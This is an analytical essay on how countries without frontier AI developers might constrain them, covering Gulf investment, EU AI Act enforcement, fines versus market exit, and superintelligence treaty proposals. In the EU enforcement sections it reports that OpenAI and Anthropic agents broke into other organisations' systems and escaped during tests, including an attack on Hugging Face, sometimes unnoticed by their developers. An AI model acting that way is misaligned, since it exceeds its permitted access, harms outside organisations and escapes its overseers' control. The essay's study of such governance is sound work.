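The Gulf states fail Dylan's three conditions for leverage more clearly than the Netherlands does. Developers can raise money on public markets instead of from the Gulf, and can replace a Gulf site within weeks or months. If the UAE closed Stargate, it would lose income from a project costing $30 billion, while OpenAI would lose a small part of its capacity. The UAE also could not withstand escalation for long, because the United States supplies its chips and much of its defence.

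Emirati investments in the United States add to this exposure. In October 2025 MGX joined a group buying Aligned Data Centers, an American company, for about $40 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). Washington could freeze such assets or force their sale, so American holdings that a government sees as a source of influence over the United States also give the United States leverage over that government.

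The Gulf states would have more influence if they acted together, since a developer could no longer use an offer from Saudi Arabia to get better terms from the UAE. Power shortages in the US would also make a joint refusal to host harder for developers to work around. But the Gulf states want to replace their oil income, and each gains when a tenant chooses its site over a neighbour's.

### Has a Gulf state ever set a safety condition?

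No Gulf state is known to have made its money or its sites conditional on safer AI. In May 2026 MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", but Anthropic was already doing that work. The 2025 partnership between the United States and the UAE has the general aim of developing safe AI, according to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*, but this is much weaker than a right to withdraw money or stop a training run. The UAE and Bahrain signed the September 2026 leaders' call on AI without announcing any safety conditions on their money or sites. Investment contracts are private, so a fund may have asked for more than anyone has reported.

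The Gulf states also have less reason than most outsiders to ask developers to take fewer risks. As in the example of 61 countries, an outsider with a larger share of the gains is willing to accept more risk, and MGX's $20 billion gain on Anthropic makes the UAE more willing to do so. Slower development would reduce the value of the UAE's shares and leave it with data centres built for faster growth.

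Abu Dhabi could still attach a small condition to the opening of each new section of Stargate UAE, requiring OpenAI to keep records of outgoing traffic and report escapes to the host government. Complying would cost OpenAI far less than losing the section, and Washington would have little reason to retaliate over a rule that did not help China. Abu Dhabi could also present the rule as protection for its own ministries and oil company, which will depend on the same models.

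## Conditions on market access

A country can set conditions that an AI developer must meet to sell its products there, even if the country does not host the developer's data centres or own its shares. Similarly, a Japanese carmaker has to pass European safety tests before it can sell a car in Europe, although no European official has authority over its factories in Japan. A government can enforce its conditions by fining the seller, ordering app stores to drop the product, or forbidding its own ministries to buy it.

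A developer that dislikes a condition can stop selling in that country, so a government's strongest threat is the loss of its market. Among jurisdictions without frontier AI developers, the European Union, with about 450 million people, has the largest market and has gone furthest in setting conditions for general-purpose models.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. These companies must keep technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

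Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. This threshold is a tenth of the one Schwab and colleagues used to identify frontier developers, so the duties also cover models some way behind the frontier.

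The Act describes these duties in general terms. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains in detail how a company can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, and Meta is the best-known company that did not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

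Signing the code brings a company more trust from the Commission and probably fewer questions, but it doesn't prove compliance. Schwab and colleagues explain that only official technical standards could create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exist yet for general-purpose models. A 2026 law amending the Act also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Meta therefore has to meet its duties under the Act but can choose how.

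### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. Christoph describes three powers, which the Commission can use in order of severity:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with outside experts and access to the source code.
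3. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it.

The Commission can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for ignoring an information request, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3% and links the 1% to a separate rule for AI systems.

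The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Some requests went to the most advanced developers and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content.

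OpenAI and Anthropic received closer attention because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews). On 6 November the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told journalists that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, but a legal duty to report had still put Brussels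 in a better position than Canberra.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the information requests. After four months, the Commission had used only the mildest of its three powers and had issued no fines.

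That pace is not unusual. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining similar powers over large platforms, but issued no fines in the first year. But the AI Office has fewer people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and others wrote to EU leaders, pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and asking the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

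### Models that are not on sale

The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet placed on the market. The agents that attacked other organisations were being tested, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover what happened.

The Commission reads the rules more broadly. An official quoted by Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek notes that providers of models with systemic risk have to assess risks from development as well as use.

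Companies may challenge either reading in court. The official's reading lets the EU act only after an escape, when harm may already have happened. The risk-assessment reading would be more useful because it would let the Commission ask about precautions before anything went wrong. But it would still not apply to a developer that sells nothing in the EU, and neither would Australia's planned law.

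### The Brussels effect, premise by premise

EU rules can influence what companies do elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The EU doesn't have to persuade other governments to copy its rules, because firms may find it cheaper to follow the strictest major standard everywhere. Her argument has five premises:

1. The market is too large for companies to give up.
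2. The regulator has the expertise and the penalties to enforce its rules.
3. The rules are stricter than those of other large markets.
4. Companies cannot escape the rules by moving, because the rules follow the customers.
5. Making one version of the product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate one for Europe.

The premise about market size looks sound for companies selling AI. The EU produces about 18% of the world's output, and its share of the market open to American developers is larger because they don't offer their models in mainland China. The premise about enforcement is weaker, since 36 evaluators have to deal with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

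The EU's rules are stricter than American ones, but perhaps by less than Europeans think. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires frontier developers to disclose some of their safety practices. Leicht, a critic of attempts to govern American developers from abroad, doubts in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the EU's transparency rules added enough to justify the effort. The EU can't take much credit when companies adopt a precaution that an American state already requires.

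The EU AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever they are trained, so a developer cannot avoid it by training in Texas instead of Paris. Moving does avoid the Act for models the company uses only internally, because those models have no customers in the EU.

### One model or different paperwork

The premise that companies will sell a single version worldwide is the most disputed, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Christoph argues that companies followed the EU's data-protection law worldwide because it forced them to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and keeping a second, weaker system for other countries made no economic sense. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documents only to European customers. Once the model is built, the extra paperwork costs little. Christoph makes a partial exception for frontier models,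 where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the Code of Practice already apply to the model, not the products built on it. Adapting the model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it. Leicht, who opposes this strategy, agrees that companies can't develop wholly separate products for Europe, and concludes that conditions on market entry in effect regulate development.

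Each side is right about some of the duties:

| Duty | Can the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documents for regulators and business customers | Yes |
| Reporting an incident | Yes, though a repair to the model would reach everyone |
| Filtering users' requests and the model's answers | Yes, by the user's location |
| Testing before release | Partly, because it can release the model elsewhere first |
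| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by keeping a second version |
| Protecting the model from theft | No, if it uses the same model everywhere |

A new EU ban shows how conditions on market access might work. Since 2 December 2026 companies may not sell or use in the EU any AI system that generates sexual images of people without their consent, and breaches can cost up to 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). A company could respond by retraining its image model, which would protect people everywhere, or it could block such requests from European users and leave the model unchanged.

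Testing also has an effect that is harder to confine to one region. If an evaluation for EU regulators finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer knows this about the version it sells in the United States too. It could still release the model there, but the test results could be used as evidence against it in an American court if the model contributed to harm.

The Brussels effect is therefore probably real for security and for training that changes how the model behaves, but weak for disclosure. Timing matters most for a country worried about catastrophe. However, a developer that has to wait for a European test can still release the model in the United States on the planned day, and the risk from that release also reaches Europe.

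### Products that came late to Europe

Companies have delayed AI products in Europe several times, mostly because of privacy and competition law:

| Product | Absence from the EU | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Italy only) | About four weeks in April 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Two months after its wide release in May 2023 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About five months, until spring 2025 | Competition rules |
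| Meta AI assistant | Planned for mid-2024, arrived in March 2025 | Use of personal data for training |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | Licence excluded EU users from September 2024 | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

These cases all began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they are indirect evidence about the Act. They do show that a company can release a product later in one market than in others. Most of the products eventually reached Europe, which suggests that the companies wanted European customers enough to make some changes.

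The Italian case is the most encouraging for regulators. Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people in Europe to object to the use of their data in training. One national regulator had won changes for people across Europe in a month. But the changes were easy to make, and they affected how OpenAI handled data much more than what its model could do.

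Meta's licence shows a limit of market access conditions when anyone can download a model. Excluding Europe from the licence protects Meta from European law, but people in Europe can still break the licence and use the model, and criminals anywhere can use it to harm Europeans.

### A fine or the loss of the market

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an unaudited figure. Four such quarters would bring in $67.2 billion, and 3% of that is $2 billion. The cost of leaving the EU depends on how much of the revenue comes from there. These are the results for four possible shares:

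| EU share of revenue | Revenue lost each year by leaving | Months of EU sales needed to cover the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.4 billion | 7.2 |
| 10% | $6.7 billion | 3.6 |
| 20% | $13.4 billion | 1.8 |
| 30% | $20.2 billion | 1.2 |

The true share is probably below 30%, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, gets a little under 30% of its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

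A company that leaves also saves the cost of running its models for European customers. If 40% of the revenue remains after those costs, a company that earns 20% of its revenue in Europe would lose $5.4 billion a year by leaving, more than two and a half times the maximum fine. The yearly loss would equal the fine at a share of 7.5%, so Anthropic would prefer paying one maximum fine to leaving unless its European share were smaller than that.

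The fine may be a weaker deterrent than it first appears, because a company could treat it as a cost of doing business. Suppose that waiting a month for an outside test would cost Anthropic a tenth of one month's revenue, or $560 million. If it expects a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine, its expected loss from skipping the test is $500 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so it would skip the test. On the same assumptions, a one-in-four chance of exclusion from the EU for a year would have an expected cost of over $1.3 billion, so it would wait.

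The Act also bases the fine on the previous financial year. If a company's revenue doubles every year, 3% of last year's turnover is only 1.5% of this year's. The fine would be much heavier for Google, since all of Alphabet's turnover counts, including revenue from outside AI such as search advertising. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion.

The Commission's power to restrict a model is therefore its best threat against a fast-growing developer, but it is less credible than a fine. A fine would not directly harm Europe, whereas withdrawing a model would disrupt the hospitals, banks and software companies that use it, and they would complain to their governments at once. A developer may reasonably expect the Commission to ban a model only after a very serious incident. Restricting new models would be easier than banning existing ones, because European businesses would not yet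 depend on the new models.

### Retaliation from Washington

If a country enforces its conditions, the United States can retaliate in areas that have nothing to do with AI, as it has over taxes on digital companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. France adopted a similar tax in 2019 and kept it even though the United States prepared tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods. The United States suspended those tariffs in January 2021.

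Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had much more to lose than France, which also had the support of the EU's trade policy. The EU as a whole can withstand tariffs better than either country, but it has had its own disputes with the United States. Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. Despite this threat, the Commission later fined X €120 million. Weeks after that fine, in December, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country.

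American pressure also works before any rule is broken. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) argues that commitments made to avoid higher US tariffs and export controls have shaped European AI policy. These include promises to buy many American AI chips and to invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States. Europe needs those chips for its planned gigafactories, so the US government could respond to a ban on an American model by delaying their delivery.

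Leicht concludes that serious enforcement is unrealistic. When a requirement becomes too annoying, he argues, a frontier developer can quickly enlist the US administration and use its economic weight to get around it. He thinks such rules work best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can then build habits of compliance that survive later opposition, as happened with data protection. He believes AI is now too prominent for that, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

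He doesn't dismiss the rules, and calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool for implementing them. His prediction is about burdensome enforcement, which the Commission has not yet attempted, so the information requests don't refute it. The Commission may be silent on formal proceedings because it fears Washington, or because the 36 people reading two large companies' replies need more time. A better test will be whether it orders OpenAI or Anthropic to make an expensive change, and whether it keeps the order in place if the US makes threats.

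The Commission's position has improved somewhat. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Several American states are also investigating the incidents. A company under investigation at home will find it harder to present the same questions from Brussels as an attack on America. But the president can still threaten tariffs, and Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings could cause new tension.

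European governments disagree with Leicht about what they should ask for, but some of their critics want them to use existing law. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objects that a worldwide agreement will take years to negotiate. According to cash.ch, he argues that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions.

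### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few other countries could support the EU with similar rules of their own. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in their twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

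The binding provisions mostly apply to businesses and public bodies that use AI. Only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea comes closest, with a law that requires AI companies, including developers, to assess and manage risks. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted strict duties for providers, but their parliaments had not passed them. South Africa had no relevant rules after withdrawing a draft policy in April.

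Governments have more often given themselves the task of monitoring risks. Public authorities hold 46% of the duties to assess large-scale risks, and the United Kingdom alone accounts for a third of these. None of the authorities' assessments takes place specifically before a model's release. Almost every evaluation body in the sample also lacks the power to act on its findings. If Britain's AI Security Institute discovers a dangerous capability, for example, it has to rely on the developer to address it voluntarily.

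The study covers what the texts require but not whether anyone obeys them, and a developer may take British advice more seriously than a law in a small market. Its categories are based partly on the EU's Act, which helps make the EU's rules look complete. Its data also predate Australia's promise in November to regulate frontier companies. Even so, a country that wanted to join the EU in requiring tests would usually have to pass a new law first.

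### Pooling several markets

In a Project Syndicate commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on the same safety requirements. Developers would have to test models before release and accept independent audits. The countries would share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and would agree on an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

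Economic output gives a rough idea of how much the pool would add. These are approximate shares of the world total in 2025:

| Market | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| European Union | 18% |
| Japan | 3.7% |
| India | 3.5% |
| Brazil | 1.9% |
| South Korea | 1.6% |
| South Africa | 0.4% |
| All six | 29% |

The United States has about 26% of the world economy. Excluding China, where American developers don't sell, the pool would make up 35% of the remaining world economy and the EU alone about 22%. Revenue from AI will not follow output exactly. India has many users who pay little, while Japan and South Korea probably spend more on AI than expected for the size of their economies.

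A developer loses more sales by refusing the conditions of a larger market, and a shared test makes those conditions easier to meet. Six separate tests would mean six sets of costs and delays, which would give a developer a reason to leave the smaller markets. If every member accepted the same results, the developer would face those costs and delays only once. Members could also share the work, so South Africa could benefit from evaluators in Europe without having its own.

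Punishing all six markets at once would be expensive for the United States, so it would more likely offer one member a tariff exemption, or early access to a new model, in exchange for dropping the test. Japan and South Korea would be the obvious targets because they rely on American defence.

A small common requirement would be most likely to succeed. The members could begin by requiring developers to give the shared institute access to a model 30 days before release and to report serious incidents within 48 hours. A month's delay would be short enough for members' own businesses to tolerate. But a developer could release the model in the United States first, giving up 35% of its potential market for only that month, and the model would be in use before the test was finished. To prevent this, the pool would have to bar any model already released elsewhere untested, a much harsher condition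 that its own companies would resist.

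## Treaties made without the United States and China

States that pool their markets can set conditions only for companies that want to sell there. A treaty can reach further because its members can also agree to restrict trade with every country that doesn't join. Countries without frontier AI developers could write such a treaty and bring it into force by themselves, as countries without nuclear weapons did with the treaty banning those weapons. They would hope the trade restrictions make staying out so expensive that the United States and China join.

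Plans of this kind limit trade with non-members to make membership more attractive. They also set a participation threshold, the number or weight of members at which a treaty's obligations begin, so that a government can sign without the risk of bearing the costs alone. Each new member then adds to the trade that the remaining non-members lose.

### Why treaties tend to stay small

Nobody can force a state to keep a treaty, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) the economist Scott Barrett looked for treaties that would survive if every country followed its own interest. In such a treaty, no member gains by leaving and no non-member gains by joining.

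Suppose that each of 50 equal countries could limit a dangerous activity. A country that does so loses 10 points, but every country, including itself, gains 4. A country that acts alone therefore loses 6 points overall. If three countries act together, each loses 10 and gains 12, and none will leave, because the other two would then stop limiting the activity. But a fourth country gets 12 points by staying out and only 6 by joining. Cooperation stops at three members, although each country would gain 190 points overall if all 50 took part. Barrett found a similar pattern in more general models. A treaty could attract many members only when it achieved little more than those countries would have achieved without it.

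Suppose members stop trading with non-members, and both countries lose 1 point for each broken link. Apart from trade, joining still leaves a country 6 points worse off, so it joins only if doing so saves at least 6 points of trade.

| Countries already in | Trade lost by staying out | Trade lost by joining | Does the next country join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 39 | No |
| 27 | 27 | 22 | No |
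| 28 | 28 | 21 | Yes |
| 40 | 40 | 9 | Yes |

Once 28 countries have joined, all the others want to join too. With fewer members, a country that joins either loses more trade than it preserves or preserves too little to cover the cost of joining. Raising the loss per trade link doesn't help much, because a country will always prefer to trade with the larger side. A treaty with ten members would leave each member 10 points worse off than having no treaty.

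A small treaty can still grow if its trade limits hurt non-members much more than members. If a non-member loses 1 point from each broken trade link and a member loses only 0.1, the eleventh country already wants to join. Members therefore need to withhold something that non-members badly need and that members can easily go without selling.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed something similar in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, almost no region joined without the tariff. A tariff of a few percent attracted most regions if the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but at $100 even a 10% tariff left many outside. The tariff threat was credible because foreign sellers respond to a small tariff by lowering their prices to keep customers, which can benefit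 the country that imposes it.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade clause

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to ban imports of products containing them. A non-member that could show it was obeying the limits was exempt from the ban. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it.

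The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Barrett attributes much of this to the trade clause. But China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries' costs. It is hard to know whether the trade clause alone would have persuaded them to join.

The United States also wanted this treaty. American officials estimated that the United States would gain more than 60 times what it spent on limiting CFCs, even if it acted alone. The United States and the European Community used more than half of the world's CFCs, so the treaty could not have taken effect without at least one of them. The treaty is good evidence that a trade clause can bring in reluctant countries once the largest users have joined, but much weaker evidence that small users can bring in the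 largest.

An AI treaty also differs from the Montreal Protocol, whose members each reduced the damage by using fewer CFCs themselves. Countries without frontier developers have no frontier training to stop, so their treaty lowers the risk only if it changes what the developer states do or slows them by withholding things they need. Until then, members bear the treaty's burdens and receive almost none of the benefit.

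### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that work on AI safety, have designed a treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, gives the basic reason for expecting agreement. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The proposal is for middle powers to begin without the superpowers and then press them to accept limits on AI development, with inspections to check compliance. It would work as follows:

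1. **Signature.** Governments sign, but their obligations don't begin until the signatories have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
2. **Export controls.** Members stop supplying AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement.
3. **Import limits.** Members restrict AI services from non-members, which would include ChatGPT and Claude.
4. **Rising penalties.** The agreement lists dangerous kinds of AI research and a response to each. As a country goes further, members move from tighter export controls to sanctions on particular targets, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
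5. **Growth.** Each new member makes membership more valuable and isolation worse. If one superpower joined, it could use the coalition against the other, which would then have a strong reason to follow.

In extreme cases, the proposal would also let members go beyond economic pressure by claiming a right of self-defence.

The threshold lets the first signatories show that they are willing to act, without having to provoke a superpower or suffer heavy losses while the coalition is weak. Developer states can see in advance, from the list of responses, what consequences they will face for each step. Because all members respond together, any retaliation should fall on all of them.

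### Would the EU and India be enough?

The European Union and India would pass the threshold on their own. They have 21.5% of world output between them, and India's population of almost 1.5 billion and the EU's 450 million make up about 23% of the world's 8.3 billion people. These are the approximate shares for several possible groups:

| Group | Share of output | Share of population | Would the treaty begin? |
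|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU and India | 21.5% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom and Canada | 29% | 9% | No |
| EU, India, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and South Africa | 29% | 29% | Yes |

The EU and India together exceed the output threshold by only 1.5 percentage points, so the treaty would not take effect if Germany, France or Italy stayed out. India is even harder to replace. Without it, the EU would still fall just short of 20% of world population after adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. India could therefore demand major concessions in return for signing.

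The threshold measures size, not leverage over AI. The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could together stop most production of advanced chips. But they have only about 11% of world output and less than 4% of the world's population, so a treaty among them would never take effect. A treaty between the EU and India would cover ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors, but not Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory chips or Japan's photoresist. Taiwan might not be able to sign at all, because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

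Supporters of a ban often propose enforcing it through the chip industry. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* correctly describes the supply chain as unusually narrow and controlled by Western countries and like-minded democracies. But one of those countries is the United States, which would be a target of this treaty.

### A draft that starts with Washington and Beijing

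The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a treaty that would instead begin with the United States and China, which would then bring in other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a company elsewhere did.

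The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold that Schwab and colleagues used to identify frontier developers, so the ban could also stop training runs by companies such as Mistral AI in France. Owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at monitored sites. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

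Other countries would have little say, because an executive council, initially the United States and China, would decide by consensus and could ignore amendments proposed by other members. But Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit some states with specific leverage over AI development, which might include the Netherlands. They also mention moving important AI data centres to third countries, which could seize the equipment if its owner left the agreement. A country such as Switzerland could gain more influence from hosting these data centres than from any export ban.

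The two plans could fit together, because Conjecture and ControlAI want to pressure countries into accepting verification rules like those MIRI has drafted. The plans differ about who has to be convinced first. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, and that the political will for their agreement did not exist. MIRI expects this to change only after something like a near miss, a surge of public support or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. An essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise recommends a deal among all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. A treaty among other countries is most useful while those two governments don't want such a deal, and may be unnecessary if they ever do.

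### Would members bear the cost?

Members such as the EU and India would immediately lose access to many of the best AI services, while the benefit would depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing. So far, the European Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, a much milder step than barring their products.

Members could try to replace the American services with their own. Leicht thinks allied democracies should build frontier models, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to an episode summary by Reed. The yearly cost would be roughly 0.5% of the combined output of the EU and India, so they could afford it. But building frontier models to replace the ones they had banned would add to the danger that the treaty exists to reduce.

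A government might still accept the cost if it considered the alternative much worse. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper behind the proposal, calls the strategy of supporting one superpower and hoping it wins the race the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, its ally could not resist anything it chose to do. Amadori, who co-wrote the proposal, thinks a government that believed this would be hard to tempt away from the coalition.

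Such a government has a very large V in the earlier test for carrying out a threat. But few governments appear to see their situation this way. Amadori accepts that most people aren't thinking about the danger and hopes that awareness campaigns will change this. For his coalition to meet its threshold, enough governments would have to change their minds at about the same time.

### Buying members off one by one

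Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what pressure on the superpowers would require, but he thinks no group of governments would agree to it. He calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Middle powers differ in their politics and interests, and he describes their governments as overstretched and short of money for global missions. He also thinks a campaign for the plan would make American voters see AI safety as a foreign attempt to regulate their economy.

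The proposal's main safeguard against defection is that members act together. The agreement fixes the response to each breach in advance, so no member has to decide alone to start a dispute with Washington. This should also help protect members from punishment, because the United States would have to retaliate against the whole EU and India at once.

A treaty helps less against rewards because, as with pooled market rules, Washington could offer one member better terms than the rest. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted an offer of this kind, giving up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI, according to Chatham House. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that staying outside both camps is also becoming harder because trade, technology and finance tie most countries closely to the United States and China.

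A member that left the treaty could present its choice as a sensible strategy. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and to use America's need for that help to bargain for better terms. A government that followed this advice would have good reason to sign the treaty first, because its departure would then be worth more to Washington.

A treaty that has only just passed its threshold is especially vulnerable, because every member is indispensable and Washington has to persuade only one of them to leave. In the earlier example of four states sharing the cost of a lever, an offer worth 3 points to any one of them would have ended the effort. In a treaty between the EU and India, the obvious target would be India, because its departure would cut the group's share of the world's population from 23% to 5%.

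Amadori concedes that the United States can press members separately and make early defection attractive, and that the first version of the proposal did not address this. He suggests very heavy penalties for members that leave. These would have to outweigh whatever Washington offered, and they might deter governments from signing. A larger coalition would protect the treaty better. A group with 29% of world output and population could lose South Korea or South Africa and continue, though losing India would still take it below the threshold.

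### Would the superpowers fear isolation?

The EU and India bought about a fifth of America's goods exports in 2024, worth roughly 1.4% of American output. The EU's goods exports to the United States were worth about 3% of EU output, so a complete embargo would hurt Europe about twice as much as the United States, relative to the size of their economies. In the example of 50 countries, a treaty with ten members grew only when each broken link cost non-members ten times as much as members, whereas a broad embargo would cost members more than non-members.

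Controls on chip-making equipment are closer to what the example requires. But even a three-year halt in deliveries of ASML's most advanced machines would deprive data centres of only a few months of chip production, and it would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, which the coalition would want as members. The coalition would need broader restrictions to do enough damage, and those would hurt its own members too much.

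A critic of the proposal argued to Amadori that leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori called the point reasonable, conceding that fear of isolation alone may not be enough to deter them, and said this was why the proposal went beyond economic measures. He also thought the harsher economic measures might at least slow the superpowers' programmes, and so serve as a form of denial.

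Rivalry between the superpowers might help such a treaty more than trade would. China trails the United States in frontier models by about seven months, so a treaty that froze development would stop the United States from getting further ahead. If China joined the EU and India, the coalition would have about 38% of world output and 40% of world population, which would put real pressure on Washington. But the United States would probably see the treaty as a Chinese project, and members that rely on American troops would have to reconsider their membership. India, which has a border dispute with China, might not want to stay either.

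### How much time is left

The Montreal Protocol took effect fifteen and a half months after governments adopted it. If countries other than the United States and China signed an AI treaty at the end of 2026 and brought it into force as quickly, it would take effect in the spring of 2028. If the treaty halted deliveries of chip-making machines, the supply of chips to data centres would start to fall about a year later. This timeline excludes negotiations, which have not begun.

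Meanwhile, developers are learning to do more with each chip. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to sixty every year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that is possible at the end of 2026 would need only about a thirteenth as much computing power by the spring of 2029. The embargo would therefore do less over time to keep developers from reaching that level of capability.

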